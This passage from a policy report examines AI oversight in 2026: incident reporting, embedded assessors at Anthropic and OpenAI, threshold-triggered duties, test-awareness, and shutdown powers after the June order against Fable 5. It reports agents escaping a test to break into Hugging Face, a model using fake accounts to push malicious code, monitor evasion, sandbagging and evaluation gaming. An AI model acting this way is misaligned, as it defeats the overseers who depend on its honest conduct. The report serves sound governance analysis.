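If capabilities grow gradually, incident reporting can work much as it does in aviation. Suppose AI companies have five containment failures a month and 1% of them cause serious harm. Over 20 months there would be, on average, one serious event, and investigators would have about 100 failures to study. They can find common causes, test remedies and write standards. An annual summary is slow but still useful, and a 15-day reporting deadline does little harm.

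Now suppose the danger of each failure doubles every month as the models grow more capable. In the fifth month, after about 22 failures, the expected number of serious events reaches one. An office that publishes once a year would not yet have published anything. Its older cases would also be a poor guide because they would describe weaker models.

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that a 15-day reporting deadline is more of a problem because agents can finish what they are doing before it expires than because models improve in the meantime. OpenAI's repairs after 5 July addressed the failures it knew about, but within three days the agents had found ways around them. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. By comparison, at METR's doubling time of four months, capability grows by only about 9% in 15 days.

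Early alerts are therefore worth more than statistics if growth is abrupt. The most useful report would be a few lines sent within a day of an agent crossing a boundary its developer had set. It would go to an office where someone on duty could phone the company and ask whether the test was still running. Under gradual growth, such a rule would require only a few hours of company staff time and a small government team, some of whose calls would prove unnecessary. If growth is abrupt, a call might come in time to prevent serious harm, provided the company agrees to stop the test or the official has the power to force it to.

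## Inspection of AI companies and rules triggered by test results

Inspection lets outsiders examine an AI company's model themselves, ideally before its release, instead of relying only on what the company's staff know and choose to say. Their findings can also trigger a conditional rule, which is a duty that a government or company writes in advance and that takes effect when a stated condition is met. Writing the rule in advance means officials don't have to start deciding what to do in the middle of a crisis.

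### How outsiders learn what a company has built

AI companies began by inviting outside testers in shortly before a release. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it had outside groups assess skills such as hacking, planning laboratory work and evading oversight. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US federal centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models. During one of its tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

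A test just before release comes late and examines only the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many of these risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. Testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development.

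Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. California relies instead on reports from developers. SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

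Even a thorough assessment can miss things for a long time. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report is 186 pages long and disclosed a gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The report describes the company's models as of 15 July, when the most capable was used only internally. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the public had to wait a month to read it.

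Auditors could check such reports against what a company does. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Yearly audits suit things that change slowly, such as who can override a safety decision or whether monitoring covers every team, but they are too infrequent to track capability, which grows eightfold between audits at METR's doubling time.

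Whistleblowers can raise concerns between reporting dates. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing covered employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month on the investigation. But an engineer who runs training jobs and notices that agents have started redesigning them might have no protection, because assessing risks isn't part of the engineer's job. The broader protection that Winter and Bullock want would have few drawbacks if capabilities grow gradually. If they grow abruptly, a worried employee might be the first person to tell a government, but only if they recognise the danger and are willing to risk their career.

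### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months and can see internal models, records and tools. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, leaders of several AI companies promised to give outsiders access similar to an employee's.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, which makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can give a bank orders, while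 METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require redactions in agreed categories, and decides what falls within them. |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. |
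| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | The same, but OpenAI cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings. |

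The restriction on Transluce is the most worrying one for people who expect abrupt growth, because companies use their most capable models internally first. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but the terms don't provide for a government to see them. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment for it and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI granted or refused.

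Conversations with staff are also restricted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships.

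An assessor who could read several teams' messages might have connected their scattered evidence about the runaway agents in the summer. One restricted to approved colleagues and selected records would probably have had the same partial view as everyone else.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for security flaws that attackers could use. But assessors can send a finding to a government in confidence the day they make it and delay only the public version, so that officials don't have to wait for publication to learn of a danger.

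Inspectors can find serious problems even with limited access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and discovered that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models.

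All this access is voluntary. The companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators, but an assessor that displeases a company may not be hired or invited back. Money can also weaken independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding and independence. Public funding would help most if it came with a legal right of entry, so that neither the money nor the access depended on the company.

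### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models several times in 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, though often for different reasons.

METR's (2026) review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model having been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence, but it cannot exist for a model that the company has not yet released.

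The next review, by METR (2026), covered Anthropic's claim in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests supported it and there was no public sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research.

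The October review looked at a different danger, that a model might pursue its own aims in a high-stakes setting. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to have the right aims, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

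This was a light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before METR's staff moved into the offices, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's reason for its verdict matters more than the verdict. A finding that a model is safe because it is weak goes out of date as the model's successors get stronger. A new review can replace the old one in time if capabilities grow gradually, but if they grow abruptly, officials could be relying on a reassuring document about models the company has already stopped using. A review that found strong safeguards would stay useful for longer, but Anthropic doesn't yet have such a review.

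METR had much deeper access for its November assessment, and its findings were less reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outside readers can't follow METR's full argument because of Anthropic's redactions, but a government official with a legal right to the unredacted version could.

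### Who in government could use the findings

There has to be such an official, and that person has to understand what the evidence means. In California, the quarterly summaries go to an office that mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. At the federal level, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported another change at CAISI, this time a new director.

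Inspection is hard to do from a checklist. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are reviewing, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. An AI agent is a model plus the software around it, and better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An inspector who tests only the model may therefore pass a system that is dangerous in use.

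Inspection needs few people. METR sent six to Anthropic, so a government placing similar teams at five companies would need 30. If each person cost $400,000 a year with overheads, the total would be $12 million. Inspection is therefore close to a low-regret policy, even if most reports find little of note. The obstacle is hiring, since AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more.

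Hiring them also takes so long that it has to start before an alarm. Governments also cannot rely on METR for everything, because the same small organisation is already working inside Anthropic and has agreed to one assessment at OpenAI, with another planned. If METR's methods miss a type of problem, the public will not learn about it either.

### Turning a test result into a duty

A conditional rule has four parts: a capability that someone can measure, a threshold, a duty that begins when a model crosses it, and a person who checks. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Under his rule, the developer must make sure users can't easily get this help from it, and must delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

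AI companies had already started writing such rules for themselves. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. These rules appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. Someone who doubts that a dangerous capability will arrive soon gives up little by agreeing to a duty that begins only when the capability arrives, and someone who expects it next year gets a plan in advance.

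A company that writes its own threshold can also change it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds, but they may revise it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, regardless of what its rivals did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

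Some flexibility to change thresholds is reasonable, because an old one may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a threshold doesn't constrain a company that can loosen it when a model gets close to it. A simple fix would let companies tighten a threshold immediately but require them to wait 90 days and have an outside reviewer's opinion on record before loosening one.

Rules triggered by test results have another weakness, apparent in the argument over Anthropic's July models. The company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that the tests no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. A rule therefore needs to specify how to treat a model when the company can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold. Assuming that it has causes some delay if growth is gradual. Assuming that it hasn't could mean that the duty never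 begins, since under abrupt growth the tests may saturate before anyone has built better ones.

### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains one of the most demanding conditional rules. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that point until it has specified safeguards good enough for such a model. In 2026, OpenAI stated that its Astra model had reached this threshold, and it paused some of its work.

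This counts in favour of conditional rules, because a company with strong commercial reasons to carry on announced a result against its own interest and stopped something in response. It is much weaker evidence about what a less willing company would do, since under the framework OpenAI runs the tests, an internal group reviews them, and the company's leaders decide what happens next. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, which in a fast race could remove those requirements when they are most needed.

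Choosing what to pause is as important as deciding to pause. Delaying a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal tests. Stopping all work on a model would prevent people from using it to find and fix security flaws before attackers do. For a model that is dangerous because it can hack, the first things to stop are runs with any route to the internet and training that makes it better at attacking. Defensive work could continue in a properly isolated environment, with an outsider checking the isolation.

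A government could turn this into law by taking over the fourth part of the rule and leaving much of the rest unchanged. The company would still run the tests, but an inspector could watch them, repeat them and decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. The legal force that decision should have is a question about emergency powers.

### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a rule for the whole industry. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), leading companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

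Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity. It is another way of writing the loss that OpenAI published in November:

perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, which means it is typically as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum that no company's model could go below without permission.

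Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It is easy to measure, a company can track it throughout pretraining, and it saturates more slowly than an exam score. A model also has less opportunity to recognise a test and hold back, because perplexity can be measured before the training that turns the model into an agent.

Kaplan replied four days later and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. He added that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which raises capability without lowering pretraining loss.

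The last objection is the most serious, since the rule would steer companies towards the stage of training in which OpenAI found its agents increasingly probing forbidden parts of their environment. The rule also looks easy to game. A company could flatten the probabilities its model reports without changing their order, so that the model scored worse but still chose the same words. Inspectors with access to the model could catch this, but they would have to know to look for it.

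It is also unclear how perplexity would measure distance from human ability. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that even fairly small models already beat people at this task. Today's models, including many harmless ones, are therefore far past the human level on this scale, and the companies would have to set each limit by some other judgement about danger.

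The spacing of the limits would be just as hard to choose. Suppose each new limit allowed loss to fall by another 0.02. A company would reach the next limit after about 11 months at the rate METR measured for OpenAI's models before February 2026, but in less than seven weeks at the rate since then. The faster rate would leave very little time to demonstrate safeguards and have someone check them. Perplexity might still work as one of several triggers for a closer look, but it would miss too much as the only limit.

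### How often to test

Any conditional rule can fail because a model passes the threshold between two tests. Suppose capability doubles every D months, becomes dangerous at m times the threshold, and takes L months to go from a test to a duty in force. The longest safe gap between tests is then

T = D × log₂(m) − L.

With a delay of one month, the gaps are as follows.

| Doubling time | Danger at twice the threshold | Danger at four times the threshold |
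|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 1 month | No gap is short enough | 1 month |

If capabilities doubled every four months, California's quarterly summaries would be barely frequent enough for the smaller margin, provided officials acted within a month. Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026, six months apart, would be too infrequent. These figures depend on how well capability is measured, but the result in the bottom row holds more generally. Once growth is fast enough, testing more often doesn't help, and only a lower threshold or a faster response would.

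Most outside tests still follow product launches, which is the wrong schedule for internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tried a better one, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models over the same month, whether or not a release was near. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable. Another option is to tie tests to progress. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, or after six months of other improvements. This trigger automatically makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up, but it requires inspectors who can verify the count and full assessments that take days rather than months.

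### False alarms

Frequent tests produce more false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly reports that a model has crossed a threshold 5% of the time, and each alarm stops work for three weeks. A company would lose just under two weeks a year to false alarms if it tested every month, and nearly eight if it tested every week.

A second test can greatly reduce the time lost to false alarms. If the weekly alarm led only to a retest within a day or two, and the two tests erred independently, the loss would be less than three days a year. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because a badly designed question can cause the same error in both tests. The second test should therefore use a different method, and preferably different people.

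The duty can also increase as the evidence gets stronger. A first alarm might require only tighter monitoring and a call to the regulator, while a confirmed one would require the company to stop internal use. If capabilities grow gradually, this limits the disruption from a false alarm. If they grow abruptly, some protection is in place before the dispute over the test is settled, which would not happen with a single threshold that triggered one drastic duty. Companies would also have less reason to dispute every result.

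### When models recognise tests

Falsely reassuring test results are harder to deal with, and models may increasingly produce them. METR (2026) raised this worry about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic accepts this in its August report, which lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

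The UK institute's work shows how hard test results are to interpret. Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model it tested, and newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the evaluation.

Suppose an older model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.2% of tests. If a newer model misbehaves in 3% of real tasks but recognises 95% of tests, testers would see only 0.15%. The newer model is more dangerous, but a rule based on the test would treat it as safer. A model could also stay under a capability threshold by deliberately doing badly on a hacking test.

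Inspectors can respond by relying less on formal tests. They can read records of agents' ordinary work inside the company, where the models had no test to recognise, and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in tests. They can also read a model's raw reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or examine earlier versions from the same training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising this work around the developer's own safety claims, which assessors would try to confirm or refute publicly. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine the claim, among others, that models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use. That claim is a better basis for a conditional rule than a test score, because a model would have to behave well in its everyday work to pass.

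## Emergency powers over AI systems

An assessor who finds that a model is dangerous can only ask the company to stop using it, unless the law lets someone order it to stop. Governments can prepare for this in two ways. Emergency planning settles in advance whom to call and what each organisation will do, and lets people practise. An emergency power is legal authority to restrict or shut down an AI system quickly, outside the normal process. A government with plans but no such power has to rely on the company to cooperate. In June 2026 the US government forced one of the world's most capable models offline in about a day. It had the power to do this but had not agreed with anyone on what would justify it.

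### Planning before a crisis

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Each needs a different response. Cutting off users' access would help in the biological weapons case, but it wouldn't stop a thief who already has the weights. If a system has escaped, its developer may need help from whoever owns the computers it has reached.

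A July 2025 RAND report on loss-of-control emergencies treated detection, escalation and containment as separate problems. The Hugging Face break-in a year later showed why escalation needs its own plan, because OpenAI's on-call staff saw an early alert but let the test continue.

China added AI to its national emergency plan in 2025. The think tank Chatham House has argued for drafting agreements in advance, and the argument is strongest for emergencies that cross borders. If an American company's AI agents attacked a British hospital, British officials would need to know which American office could reach the company and what evidence that office would accept. An existing agreement could settle these questions so that officials wouldn't have to negotiate them during the attack.

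Planning of this kind is cheap and mostly needs no new law. A two-day exercise for 100 people, at $2,000 per person per day, would cost $400,000. If AI capabilities grow gradually, the contacts and habits people form would still be useful in ordinary cyberattacks, so little would be wasted. But a plan that ends with asking the company to stop works only if the company agrees.

### The June 2026 order

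On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was better at hacking than nearly all human experts. Fable had extra safeguards to stop customers from using that ability. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

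Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, which he did the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

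The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Herrera and Nolan's source said there had been no earlier warning.

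The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports, and required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it cut off all of them. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

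Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

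Access ended about a day after Jassy's warning and less than five hours after the order. A government can evidently act fast against a model that runs on its developer's own servers, once a warning reaches a cabinet member.

### Was the order justified?

The government never published a full explanation. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort". Another source complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company.

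Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also mentions officials' concern that China could copy the model through distillation. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for export controls even before Fable came out, so the jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

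Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a similar weakness, companies could hardly release anything.

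Its later tests supported this. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others reached it too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also concludes that the abilities in the report were not at the cutting edge. Nearly 80 security experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

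On this evidence, the jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A more reasonable, broader worry was that Fable could still hack if its safeguards failed, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a jailbreak that defeated them generally. But that was just as true on 8 June, so officials who thought it disqualifying could have objected before the release.

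The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". The export powers it relied on were not meant for publicly accessible AI that customers use over the internet, and courts had previously treated published computer code as protected speech.

Even so, the order changed how the industry works. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. Someone else called this "a de-facto licensing regime". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. Congress had not voted for any of this, and companies could not look up the standard their models had to meet.

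### The supply-chain designation

Many people doubted the government's motives because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its models in their Pentagon work.

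The government had never before applied that label to an American business. A critic quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* argued that the power is meant for firms controlled by a foreign adversary, such as Huawei, and that by threatening Anthropic with it, the government told every company to do business on government terms or lose its business.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October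 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning complicates proposals for shutdown powers. A law requiring every developer to keep the ability to switch off its models would also give every developer a way to influence them. A military customer could treat that as a reason to distrust any developer, so a shutdown law should specify how it applies to models the armed forces are using.

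The case also shows how slow ordinary litigation is. The appeals court ruled more than six months after the designation, whereas the June export controls lasted 18 days. At that pace, a court would have decided whether the controls were lawful long after they ended.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment of Anthropic. Sacks had shown real hostility by publicly calling the company "woke", and the technical case for the order was thin. But one of Anthropic's own investors raised the alarm, OpenAI faced a similar request, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. Because the government never had to publish its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order was punitive.

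### How the proposals compare

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which was vetoed, would have required that before training a large model, developers be able to carry out a prompt full shutdown. Later proposals, from 2026, would also let officials order a shutdown.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill, which The News International describes in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). In Britain, MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Hansard's record of the June debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), includes the amendment's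 full text.

| | June 2026 order | Lieu-Moran bill | Anthropic's draft | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unspecified national security concern | A listed incident has already happened | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An AI system has helped compromise an important network, creating a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of State |
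| Evidence | None in the letter | The Secretary's own finding | Enough to persuade the judge | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Review | Negotiation | Reconsideration within about a week, then an appeals court | The judge decides before the order | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court can review enforcement |

The proposals differ most in what triggers the emergency powers. The Lieu-Moran bill counts behaviour nobody intended as an incident if it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. It also counts some behaviour that has hurt nobody, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding an action from its monitors, or getting access to its own weights without permission. This makes the bill more sensitive to early signs of lost control than Anthropic's draft. But officials could act only after an incident had happened, even if they had strong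 evidence that a model was about to help someone release a pathogen.

Anthropic's draft allows action on an imminent threat if it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. But the draft sets a very high bar for action, and Anthropic is one of the companies it would cover. Nobody could have used it to respond to the Hugging Face break-in without showing that something far worse was about to happen. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could remove some of the evidence a judge would need.

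How long emergency orders should last gets the least attention. An order under the Lieu-Moran bill has no end date. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer. Under the British amendment, a data centre could restart only after an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat, and there is no time limit on the shutdown.

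The June letter threatened criminal and civil action. The Lieu-Moran bill would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine would take about 15% of its revenue. The government could also go to court to force compliance, which would matter more to the largest companies than the fine. The British amendment would make it an offence for a data centre not to install the required shutdown equipment.

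California's recommendations of 18 November include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. If the cap were adjusted quarterly, as in the December bill, it could slow a company down over several months, but it would do little to stop an agent that is already breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

The News International reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and that senators from both parties have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks.

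In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) say they think lawmakers are dangerously unclear about who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. They cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. With that much public fear, Congress could pass a shutdown law before answering these questions.

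What an order would shut off is the hardest of the three questions. An order could stop customers from using a model, stop the company's own staff and agents from using it, stop its training, or cut power to the building. The actions listed in the Lieu-Moran bill mostly concern a product with users. The bill also covers only companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that kept its best model for internal research and sold nothing would fall outside the bill, though the Secretary could change the definitions.

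### Would an order come in time?

The Hugging Face break-in is the obvious test of the Lieu-Moran bill, and supporters have used it to argue for the bill. In August, in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu's office quoted him as saying that hacks by AI agents made the bill urgent. Yet the bill might not have applied to the break-in. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the internet. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the company had not released the main model or offered it to anyone. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its drafters could not have had this case in mind.

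Officials also have to know about an incident before they can respond. The bill gives companies 15 days to report one. Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare a case and take it to a judge.

Hours can matter because an escaped agent may spread much faster than AI capabilities improve. The growth formula from earlier in the report also applies here, with D as the time an agent needs to double the number of computers it controls. If D is six hours, that number would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in the five hours between the June order and the shutdown, 16 in the day between Jassy's warning and the shutdown, and about 4,000 in 72 hours. The six-hour figure is invented, and real agents would run out of easy targets, but a three-day procedure is clearly too slow for an agent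 that spreads at anything like this rate.

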